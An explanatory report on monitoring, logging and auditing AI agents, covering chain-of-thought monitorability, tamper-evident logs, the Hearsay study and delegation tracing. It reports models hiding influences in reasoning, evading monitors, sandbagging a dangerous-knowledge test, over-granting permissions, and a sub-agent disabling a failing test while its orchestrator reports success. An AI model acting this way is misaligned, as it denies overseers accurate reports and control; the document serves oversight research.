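Even a long chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer. In a set of health questions with a patient's opinion planted in them, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent, so a monitor reading it would have little reason to suspect the influence. The wording of a chain of thought can also mislead. In coding tasks that had no honest solution, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol wrote that it was bypassing the constraint.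 OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but such descriptions make monitoring harder whether or not they are deliberate.

Changes in model design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which repeat some of the model's internal processing before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

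#### Does training teach the model to hide it?

OpenAI aims to keep chains of thought away from the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down, which would make monitoring its chain of thought less useful.

This practice is easy to break by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, saw an early draft of the analysis. According to its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI changed the text to address Redwood's main criticisms, and the reviewer mostly agreed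 with the analysis.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for similar accidents. The same article praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding the problem, but it had happened there too, and an informed outsider could not tell. The consequences also depend on how much a company relies on this evidence, and Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely on it much.

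Results for Astra suggest that keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to stop the model from learning to control it. OpenAI tests how well models follow instructions such as using only lowercase letters in their reasoning, because a model that can control its reasoning might also be able to disguise it. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of its reasoning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but is quite confident that it was not a change in the model's architecture.

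OpenAI stresses that its worrying results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they mainly show that the model can hide its behaviour, not that it tends to. It also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules. When told to conceal its behaviour, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, and in one test just knowing that a monitor read its reasoning made its misbehaviour harder to detect. The evidence that Astra behaves better also depends partly on that reasoning. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment from the chain of thought, so some of the drop from 73 serious flags to 34 could reflect less revealing text instead of better behaviour. Other tests, which checked what Astra did, also found improvement, so less revealing text probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

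Reading actions as well as reasoning is clearly safer, but it doesn't catch everything. When OpenAI told Astra to answer badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate errors, even when it could read the full record. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives a "very high" chance that within a year this kind of monitoring won't be able to do what it does now. OpenAI is less definite, but expects to lose significant confidence in its current monitors soon if later models show similar declines. It is looking into alternatives, including wider use of activation monitoring.

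### What sub-agents change

Sub-agents multiply the material that operators have to monitor. In one security evaluation, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 sub-agents, and the run took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser. Checking each conversation separately also raises the number of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a run with one orchestrator and 20 sub-agents has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A monitor that reads the whole tree of agents as one run could avoid some of these false alarms, but it has far more text to read and may overlook a small detail.

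Operators also need to monitor the messages agents send one another, since an instruction from another agent can redirect a run. OpenAI tested this by giving agents a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Nearly all the agents found the board, as OpenAI intended. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed none of the instructions.

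This result is encouraging, but the test involved messages from unknown agents. In internal testing, OpenAI noticed agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness communicating with each other, but none of its published measurements covers how often this happens. An agent has more reason to trust its own orchestrator than an unknown agent, and improper instructions from an orchestrator are harder for a monitor to distinguish from ordinary delegation.

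Harm can also be spread across agents, with little of it in any one conversation. In one flagged case from OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action across its chat, source-control and task-tracking connections, and turned off approval for each action. Even if nothing goes wrong during setup, the helper could do damage weeks later by using a permission it never needed. A monitor reading only the later run would see an agent acting within its permissions.

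In the invoicing example, a monitor checking single actions would see the library updater edit a test file, which is routine in programming. A monitor reading the updater's whole conversation would see it disable a failing test and then report this accurately. The orchestrator's conversation contains only the report that the tests pass. To detect that Ines received an incomplete account, a monitor would have to combine information from all three levels. Even then, it would probably classify the case as overstated success, which OpenAI counts as low severity, so no one would page a security team.

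## What logs record and what they can prove

Monitoring helps only while a run is in progress. If the wholesale company learns of the disabled test a month later, because customers dispute their invoices, it has to work from the log. How much it can establish depends first on what the entries contain.

### What a log entry needs

A useful log entry records the time, the agent that acted, its parent (the agent that started it) and the model version. It also records the tool, the arguments (the exact inputs the agent supplied) and the result, as well as which permission allowed the action and whether a person approved it. The table below shows entries that a log of Ines's task might include. It omits the ticket reader's entries and the model version, which is the same throughout.

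| Time | Agent | Parent | Tool and arguments | Result | Permission used | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Orchestrator | None | Start code editor: "correct the doubled tax" | Started | Start sub-agents | Ines's request |
| 10:08 | Code editor | Orchestrator | Start library updater: "update the tax library, run the tests" | Started | Start sub-agents | None |
| 10:10 | Library updater | Code editor | Install tax library 3.1 | Installed | Install software | Automatic check |
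| 10:11 | Library updater | Code editor | Run tests | 211 passed, 1 failed | Run commands | None |
| 10:12 | Library updater | Code editor | Edit test file: skip the rounding test | File changed | Edit project files | None |
| 10:13 | Library updater | Code editor | Run tests | 211 passed, 1 skipped | Run commands | None |
| 10:14 | Library updater | Code editor | Report: "library updated, one test disabled, all others pass" | Delivered | Not needed | None |
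| 10:16 | Code editor | Orchestrator | Report: "tax corrected, library updated, tests pass" | Delivered | Not needed | None |
| 10:17 | Orchestrator | None | Post in team channel: "invoicing error fixed" | Posted | Send messages | Ines's request |

These entries show that the library updater disabled a test a minute after it failed, that no person approved the edit, and that the code editor left the edit out of its report. Connecting each permission to the person who granted it requires a separate record of delegation.

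Many logs lack some of these fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, want the harness to log every transfer of information, including when it compacts the conversation. They cite tests in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. If an agent breaks an instruction that the harness has dropped, a log of tool calls shows the violation but doesn't explain why it happened.

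Separate fields also make a log easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that divides each event into eight parts: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, its effects, the information the agent relied on, the versions of the code, and any delegation. In a simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the dedicated field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigator would probably gain less.

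By design, the recorder omits the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues give several reasons, including privacy and model providers' contracts, which may forbid storing it. The log can therefore show that an agent proposed a command and that a policy check blocked it, but not the reasoning behind the proposal.

A model version in a log is useful only if someone can find out what that version was and who put it into service. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record of each model's history from training data to deployment, including approvals and waivers. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to piece together from configuration files and emails which version answered the customer, what settings it used and who approved it. The proposed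 record covers the model's history but not what an agent did during a particular run, so an investigator would also need a log of the run.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

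On one view, an auditor needs to know what the agent did, in what context (including failed attempts, approvals and handovers between agents), whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. A log can provide good evidence on four of these questions but not on the other. For example, if a log includes every email an agent sent but not an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, the auditor can't tell an ordinary message from a second attempt to get around the check.

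Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. Suppose the wholesale company forbids agents to disable tests without a person's approval. If an entry for a disabled test has "None" in the approval column, it shows a violation. Without that column, the same entry could be either a violation or an approved edit.

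Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects as evidence that current agents are far from auditable. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings measure security, not auditability, but argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The inference is loose, since a program can have an insecure tool and still accurately log what the tool did.

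One method recovers some information without any log by hiding statistical signals in the text each agent generates. An auditor with the right key can later use these signals to identify which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but only 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed every agent identifier. It is a poor substitute for a log because the operator has to set it up beforehand and it can't show whether an agent followed the rules.

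### How a hash chain works

Most proposals for trustworthy logs use a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

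*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. In this example, someone later rewrites the middle of three entries from the log above to hide the disabled test. The four-character fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Text after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 10:11, run tests: 1 failed | *H*(0000, *e*₁) = 7c1e | Same | 7c1e |
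| *e*₂ | 10:12, edit test file: skip a test | *H*(7c1e, *e*₂) = b940 | 10:12, edit test file: correct a comment | 51a6 |
| *e*₃ | 10:13, run tests: 1 skipped | *H*(b940, *e*₃) = 2fd8 | Same | e07b |

A checker recomputes the chain and finds that 51a6 doesn't match the stored b940. Replacing b940 with 51a6 only moves the mismatch to the third entry. Deleting the second entry, or swapping it with the third, also breaks the chain.

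However, anyone who controls the whole log can replace every fingerprint from the changed entry onwards, ending with e07b, and the chain will be consistent again. Detecting this requires someone else to have kept the original final value, 2fd8, which is short enough to keep easily and covers every earlier entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well a chain detects tampering without such a copy. They edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, one at a time. The chain revealed nine of the ten edits but missed the edit to the last event, because there was no later fingerprint to check it against. It also detected no forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log with a common beginning and shows them to different people. Each version is a valid chain, so checking one alone doesn't reveal the fork.

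A digital signature adds proof of who produced a record. Nian and colleagues rank logs from least to most protected: logs with no protection, logs that only allow additions, logs with a hash chain, and signed logs.

### Chains over false records

Neither a chain nor a signature can show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness had originally written "correct a comment" at 10:12, b940 would have been a different value and every later check would still have succeeded. Chains and signatures also can't reveal that the harness never wrote an entry.

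In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and then altered the program so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs, the altered program left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, claiming that the agent had re-run all the tests and that they passed. The chain verified on all 28 records, as expected from how hash chains work, so a verified record is not necessarily true.

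Dai and colleagues take their paper's title from the courtroom rule on hearsay. They call a record hearsay if the only evidence for it comes from the harness that wrote it. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three frameworks keep a log that only allows additions, but only the harness writes to it. The other 13, including OpenAI's Codex, lack even that kind of audit log. Claude Code was not in the sample because its source code isn't public.

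A language model did the examination, quoting a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated it, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. No person checked this result. Two people checked a sample of the model's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just below the 80% minimum the researchers had set, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The main finding is still fairly safe, because the code is public and a framework's maintainers could refute it with a single counterexample.

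Records can also be incomplete even when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's gpt-5.5, unmodified SWE-agent produced 19 records with missing tool calls, omitting 37 of 412 calls in total.

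Almost all the missing entries were for calls that the harness had refused to run, so they conceal what the model tried to do rather than changes to files. An auditor would still want to know if one of those calls had been an attempt to delete a database. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A reader can't tell from a record whether it is one of the 33.

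### What a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reader could spot a false record from its content. They ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Eight tasks reproduced faults from real software incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the 140 records. With each record, they received the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code after it, both from outside the harness.

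The readers usually worked out what had been wrong with the code. Claude named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%. The two outside items explain some of this success, since Claude named the fault in 64% of runs with those alone. But Claude did as well with the record alone as with everything together, so the record was clearly informative.

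The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and indicate whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported those passages. Claude claimed such support for 87% of its quotations, but a mechanical check found it for 69%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. The check was also lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had recorded as support. A company that has a model review its agents' logs may therefore get a confident verdict based mostly on what the agents wrote about themselves.

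Dai and colleagues then made altered copies of 115 records. In each copy they removed something, changed something (turning a failed test into a passed one, for instance) or added something that never happened. Readers saw one copy at a time and had to decide whether anyone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies it flagged | Unaltered copies it flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
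| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Claude was best at telling altered records from genuine ones, but it still missed half of the altered ones. Gemini caught most of them, but only by also flagging a great many genuine records. If 1 record in 100 were altered, only about 9% of the records Claude flagged would be altered, because genuine records would far outnumber altered ones. Most alerts from a monitor can be false for the same reason.

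These rates apply to careful forgeries. The researchers refined their alterations over five rounds, until another session of Claude, shown both copies, could barely pick out the altered one. Cruder changes would be easier to notice. The human judges were 20 volunteers whom the researchers knew, with three judging each copy. Professional auditors might do better, but even they probably couldn't reliably notice a missing entry if the remaining ones fit together. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek doubted more of the honest records than of the incomplete ones.

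### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose comparing the harness's record with one that the harness didn't write. A harness has to send requests to the model and act on the machine, so they placed a recorder at each of these points. One sits between the harness and the model and stores every request and reply. The other logs every program that starts on the machine and every file that changes. Together, the recorders produce a ledger that the harness can't alter.

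A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. The harness left out any model reply that appears only in the ledger, and added or changed any passage that appears only in its own record. The program matches text mechanically, so nobody has to judge what looks suspicious. It correctly identified all 28 of aider's deliberately false records.

The most convincing test used 84 new runs with gpt-5.5 on three harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before these runs. They then made 66 altered copies of the records, and the program detected 64 of them. It reported no false additions or changes in the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of those records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

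Fixing the rules in advance mattered because the program needs exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write but that never reaches the model. In an earlier test, the program detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. These false alarms fell to one only after the researchers examined the records and added more exemptions. Operators who apply this method to a new harness should expect a similar period of adjustment. To check that the rules hadn't become too permissive, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

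They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false passages that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. The program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how often. A one-line change stopped this in a second round but caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

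A harness could also give the model false results. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness change a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The false result then entered the ledger as part of the conversation with the model. But the recorder on the machine had stored the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and there were no false alarms in 14 honest runs. A change to a run's final tool output is harder to catch, because that output never goes back to the model and the ledger holds only its exit code.

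In the invoicing example, the ledger would confirm that a test had failed and that the test file had changed a minute later. It wouldn't raise an alarm, because the harness's log was accurate. The company would still need a person or program to read the log and notice that the change followed the failure.

### Who keeps the second record

The method assumes that the operator is honest. In the experiments, the researchers ran the ledger themselves. Whoever owns the ledger's database can remove the protection against changes. In a dispute between the wholesale company and its customers, the company would probably hold both the log and the ledger, so the customers would have little reason to trust either.

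The company that provides the model could offer an independent check on the log, since it may keep its own copy of every request and reply. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, OpenAI returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Customers who have opted into zero data retention, which protects their privacy, wouldn't have this check.

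Even a complete copy held by the provider is independent only of the deployer. With Codex, OpenAI makes the harness, runs the model and would hold that copy. The copy is good enough evidence if a customer accuses the wholesale company of changing its log, but much weaker if the wholesale company accuses OpenAI. The experiments didn't include an operator and a provider working together to falsify the evidence, and the method wouldn't expose them if their two copies matched. A third party, such as the company that hosts the machine, would have to run one of the recorders.

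The test conditions were also much simpler than ordinary use. Each task lasted at most seven minutes, took place in a sandbox and involved only programming. In the 84-run test, the sandbox's only outside connection was to the model, and it passed through the recorder. An agent that sends email or uses a remote payment service needs other connections, and each would need its own recorder. The recorder on the machine can't observe what a remote service does with a request. If sub-agents ran on several machines, someone would also have to combine several ledgers.

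*Hearsay* is a preprint, so its results need independent confirmation. Its predictions were registered before the experiments were run, and its records and code have been released, which makes the work unusually easy to check. The paper reports that 45 of 59 later predictions held as written. Its central argument, that an auditor has nothing to compare a single writer's record with, doesn't depend on the exact detection rates.

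*Hearsay* also differs here from *Auditable Agents*, which gives signed logs its highest rating for integrity because others can verify them without the original system. That verification shows who signed the log and that nobody has changed it since, but a log would still get that rating if the harness had signed its own false entries.

### What external anchoring adds

Anchoring means publishing a log's fingerprint somewhere its owner can't change it. Agent Flight Recorder does this with a public blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls. It groups events into batches, typically of 100, and combines their fingerprints in pairs until one value remains for the whole batch (a Merkle tree). It then links this value to the previous batch's value and publishes the 32-byte result. To prove later that an event belonged to a batch of 100, the operator needs only about seven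 other fingerprints, not the other 99 events.

In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, batching events closed the gap at the end of the log, and publishing the fingerprints exposed every fork. After publication, an operator can't quietly rewrite the past or show different histories to a customer and a court. Events aren't protected while they wait for the next publication, which can take up to 100 seconds with one event per second and batches of 100. Publishing fingerprints also doesn't help if the operator loses or withholds the events themselves, because they can't be recovered from the fingerprint alone.

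Anchoring doesn't make a log true or complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If an action bypasses the recorder, the published fingerprint covers a log that omits it. If an attacker takes over the machine, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards. Anchoring a ledger kept by a second writer would be stronger than either measure alone, because the second writer makes false entries by the harness detectable and the anchor prevents anyone from revising the ledger later.

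A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that when the parties can agree in advance on someone to trust, a timestamping service or a public transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. Dai and colleagues used a public timestamping service for their ledger. The wholesale company could name such a service in its contracts. A blockchain is more useful when organisations' agents deal with each other before the organisations have agreed on anything.

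### What it costs to keep these records

The basic fields and fingerprints take up little storage, even when an agent starts dozens of others. Agent Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so a million events would take up about half a gigabyte. But these were mostly simulated events with short contents, and a real tool call can return a long file or a whole web page.

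Full contents take more space, and how much more depends heavily on how the harness stores them. If each of 200 steps adds 5 kilobytes to a conversation, the finished conversation is 1 megabyte. A harness that saves the whole conversation again after every step writes about 100 megabytes. It can avoid nearly all of this duplication by storing each passage once and referring to it by its fingerprint afterwards.

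Dai and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. Their ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked but took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. A well-designed second record would therefore roughly double the storage. That is affordable for a company that already keeps its agents' logs, but less so for one that keeps none.

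Logging adds little delay. Agent Flight Recorder typically took 48 millionths of a second to record an event. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. That delay includes both the check and the logging, and is far shorter than the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to reply. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and about $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. They measured the computation required but assumed the fees.

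The objection is strongest against keeping full records forever. A company could keep the basic fields and fingerprints for a long time and delete the full contents sooner, subject to legal requirements. In a later dispute, the log would still show that the library updater had edited a test file at 10:12. If anyone else had kept a copy of the edit, they could check it against the fingerprint, but nobody could recover the text from the fingerprint alone.

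## Tracing a sub-agent's actions to the person who authorised them

A log can record every action accurately and still not show whose authority an agent was using. In the invoicing example, suppose the invoicing system's log shows that the company's agent account opened a customer's invoice at 10:09. Ines and Karl had both given the agent work by then, and either task could have required that invoice. If the customer asks why someone opened it, the company needs to know what caused the action and who authorised it. The cause and the source of authority can differ, and most logging tools track only the cause.

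### Two graphs

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) separate the two questions with two graphs. The points in the execution graph are events, mostly tool calls, and its arrows run from each event to the events it caused. Ordinary tracing software builds this graph by passing an identifier along with each request. A trace usually covers one connected piece of the graph.

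Each point in the authority graph is a delegation, which is a grant of authority from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another. A delegation can outlast any single run. An arrow runs from one delegation to another made under it, as when an orchestrator hands part of its task to a sub-agent. A delegation's lineage is the set of delegations it descends from. Connecting the graphs also requires a list that assigns every event to the delegation under which it took place.

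The World Wide Web Consortium's provenance model already has a link, "actedOnBehalfOf", for recording that one agent acted for another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that following these links from end to end gives the whole delegation chain. However, a job with several sub-agents and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph so large that it is slow to search.

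The two graphs often divide the same events differently. If the code editor asks an agent in the IT department to put the corrected program into service, that request causes everything the IT agent then does, so it all belongs to one trace. But the IT agent acts on a standing grant from its own department, so the trace contains two delegations. If Karl authorises the agent to send reminders every Monday for a year, each Monday's run produces a new trace under the same delegation. Parallel searches and retries can also split a single afternoon's work into several traces under one delegation.

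### What ordinary records leave open

Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. Their main claim is that ordinary logs and traces don't determine which delegation an action belonged to. They illustrate it with six events by one agent working under two delegations at once. The first five columns below follow their example, and the last shows a different way to assign the events to delegations that fits the same record.

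| Event | Tool | Action | Trace | Delegation, if it follows the trace | Delegation, on another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Drive | Read a file | A | 1 | 1 |
| *e*₂ | Slack | Read a channel | B | 2 | 1 |
| *e*₃ | Drive | Read another file | A | 1 | 2 |
| *e*₄ | Confluence | Read a page | B | 2 | 2 |
| *e*₅ | Slack | Post a message | B | 2 | 1 |
| *e*₆ | Drive | Write a file | A | 1 | 2 |

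Mishra and Sharad's second assignment groups events by tool and gives all the Drive events to delegation 1. In the printed example, this is identical to the first assignment, because trace A consists of exactly the three Drive events, although they present the two as incompatible. The assignment in the last column does differ from the first. Under it, delegation 1 covers reading a file and a Slack channel and then posting a message, while delegation 2 covers reading a file and a Confluence page and then writing a document. Both are plausible office tasks and are consistent with the record. Six events and two delegations allow 62 assignments in which each delegation has at least one event.

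The general proposition doesn't depend on the faulty example. It states that if no recorded attribute encodes delegation, at least two different assignments of events to delegations are compatible with the same record. This is because the events in any record of two or more can be divided between two delegations in more than one way. Nothing in the record depends on how they are divided, so the record is the same in each case, and no analysis of it can recover which assignment was true.

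This result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which real records often violate. If Ines and Karl had separate agent accounts, the account name would usually show who authorised an action. Permissions help too, because a Slack message couldn't be Karl's if his delegation didn't cover Slack. When the account is shared and the permissions overlap, an investigator can still make a good guess from the timing and content, but can't prove it to a customer who disagrees.

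### Why a session number is not enough

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why stamping every event with a session or task number is not enough to trace a delegation. Sub-agents on different systems start their own sessions, so one delegation ends up with several unrelated numbers. Retries add more numbers. A flat number also doesn't record which delegation led to which, so nobody can use it to find everything done under Ines's delegation, including the work of the library updater two levels down.

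They derive four requirements for a record that can answer such questions.

| Requirement | Meaning | What the company would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent delegation context | Every event carries the identifier of a lasting delegation | It couldn't separate Ines's events from Karl's under the shared account |
| Authority separate from causality | The record stores the delegation and the trace independently | It would attribute the IT agent's work to Ines because her task triggered it |
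| Lineage through sub-agents | Each delegation links to the one it came from | The library updater's actions would lead back only to the code editor |
| Common terms across tools | "Read", "write", "share" and "invoke" mean the same everywhere | It would need a separate search for each tool, then have to match the results by hand |

Existing tracing software can carry a delegation number as an extra label. Mishra and Sharad argue that a label alone doesn't settle who may issue the number, how it relates to sub-agents' numbers, or what a missing number means. An event without a number could be an action nobody delegated, or an ordinary action whose label got lost.

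### Recording the delegation at a gateway

Because this information is hard to recover later, Mishra and Sharad propose recording it as each action happens. They use a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When Ines makes her request, the gateway checks who she is and issues a delegation identifier tied to her account and the time. It attaches this identifier to every tool call made under that delegation, and links each sub-agent's delegation to its parent delegation. It also translates each tool's terms into the shared ones, so that "addMember" in one product and "createLink" in another both become "share". If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound rather than inferring one.

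The gateway records the time, person, agent, tool, action and delegation, and usually the resource, without needing to read prompts or documents. The minimal format makes the link to a parent delegation optional, but tracing the chain of delegations depends on that link, so a company whose agents start sub-agents should require it.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested whether groups of agents preserve delegation information as they hand work on. Complete lineage survived in only 178 of 840 delegation graphs. Spelling out what each field should contain raised the share of graphs with correctly reported permissions from 5.5% to just 19.5%. In the other 676 graphs, at least one agent misreported the permission it had received. The agents had no reason to lie, so the result is a good argument for having the gateway report delegations, even though it would be simpler for agents to report their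 own. Mishra and Sharad likewise treat anything an agent adds about itself as an untrusted hint.

#### How well it works

Mishra and Sharad tested the idea on simulated office work with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, in which 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. In jobs that read from several tools in parallel, a typical delegation was split across 35 unconnected pieces of the execution graph, and grouping events by trace recovered only 6% of its events. In jobs with many retries, a typical delegation was split across 55 pieces, and grouping by trace recovered only 4%.

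Grouping by time did much better and recovered all the events of a typical delegation. For the worst 5% of delegations, it recovered at most 79% of the events in the parallel jobs and 68% in those with retries. But this measure doesn't penalise a method for including someone else's events, so a method that grouped the whole day's activity together would score 100%. The paper's text and its results table also attribute some of the figures to different methods, so the ranking of the simpler methods is uncertain.

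The gateway scored perfectly, but the researchers took the correct answers from its own records and acknowledge that its success follows from the design. The simulation instead measures how badly the alternatives fail. It is least informative about sub-agents, because in the multi-agent jobs each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace, so grouping by trace usually worked.

The gateway appears to add little data or delay. In a separate trial with real tool calls, it added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls, though Mishra and Sharad expect both to rise at full scale. Searches ran no faster than before, but they were easier for an analyst to write because they needed one to three steps instead of six to 14.

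#### What happens when an action bypasses it

If an agent reaches a tool by another route, the gateway records nothing. The perfect score covers only calls that passed through the gateway, which were 80% of the calls in the simulation. Mishra and Sharad argue that a bypass still leaves a clue, because a tool on the company's list will show no activity when investigators expect some. This works if the agent never uses the gateway for that tool, but an agent that sends ten messages through the gateway and an eleventh around it leaves no obvious gap. A network rule that blocks or reports any traffic outside the gateway gives stronger protection, but the company has to set it up separately.

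A person can also try to hide misuse by splitting it across several delegations. An employee might create ten small delegations to read one confidential document each, and an eleventh to share the contents outside the company. No single delegation looks alarming, but all eleven carry the employee's identity, so a search by person would show them together.

Finally, the gateway records whose authority an agent acted under, not what that person intended. If an agent working for Karl obeys instructions hidden in a document, the record will correctly place the action under Karl's delegation, but that does not show that Karl wanted it.

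### Finding the agent that caused a failure

To repair a system, a company also needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call identifying them failure attribution. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) formally states the usual definition, which attributes a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have turned it into a success. Checking a step directly means re-running the job with that step corrected. For the Who&When benchmark of 2025, the first major test of failure attribution, people instead chose the step by reading the logs, as *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes.

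In early tests, the best of three methods named the right step in only 14.2% of the Who&When cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia. They report that models also did badly on TRAIL, another early benchmark, where the task is to find every error in a run. TRAIL has 148 traces containing 841 errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026).

Newer figures range from 27% to 88.5%, depending mostly on where the failures come from.

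| Test | Failures | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps) | Natural | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 29 steps) | Natural | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | A model that searches the full trace | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | RecordRoute, a trained classifier | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro | Injected | RecordRoute | 88.5% |

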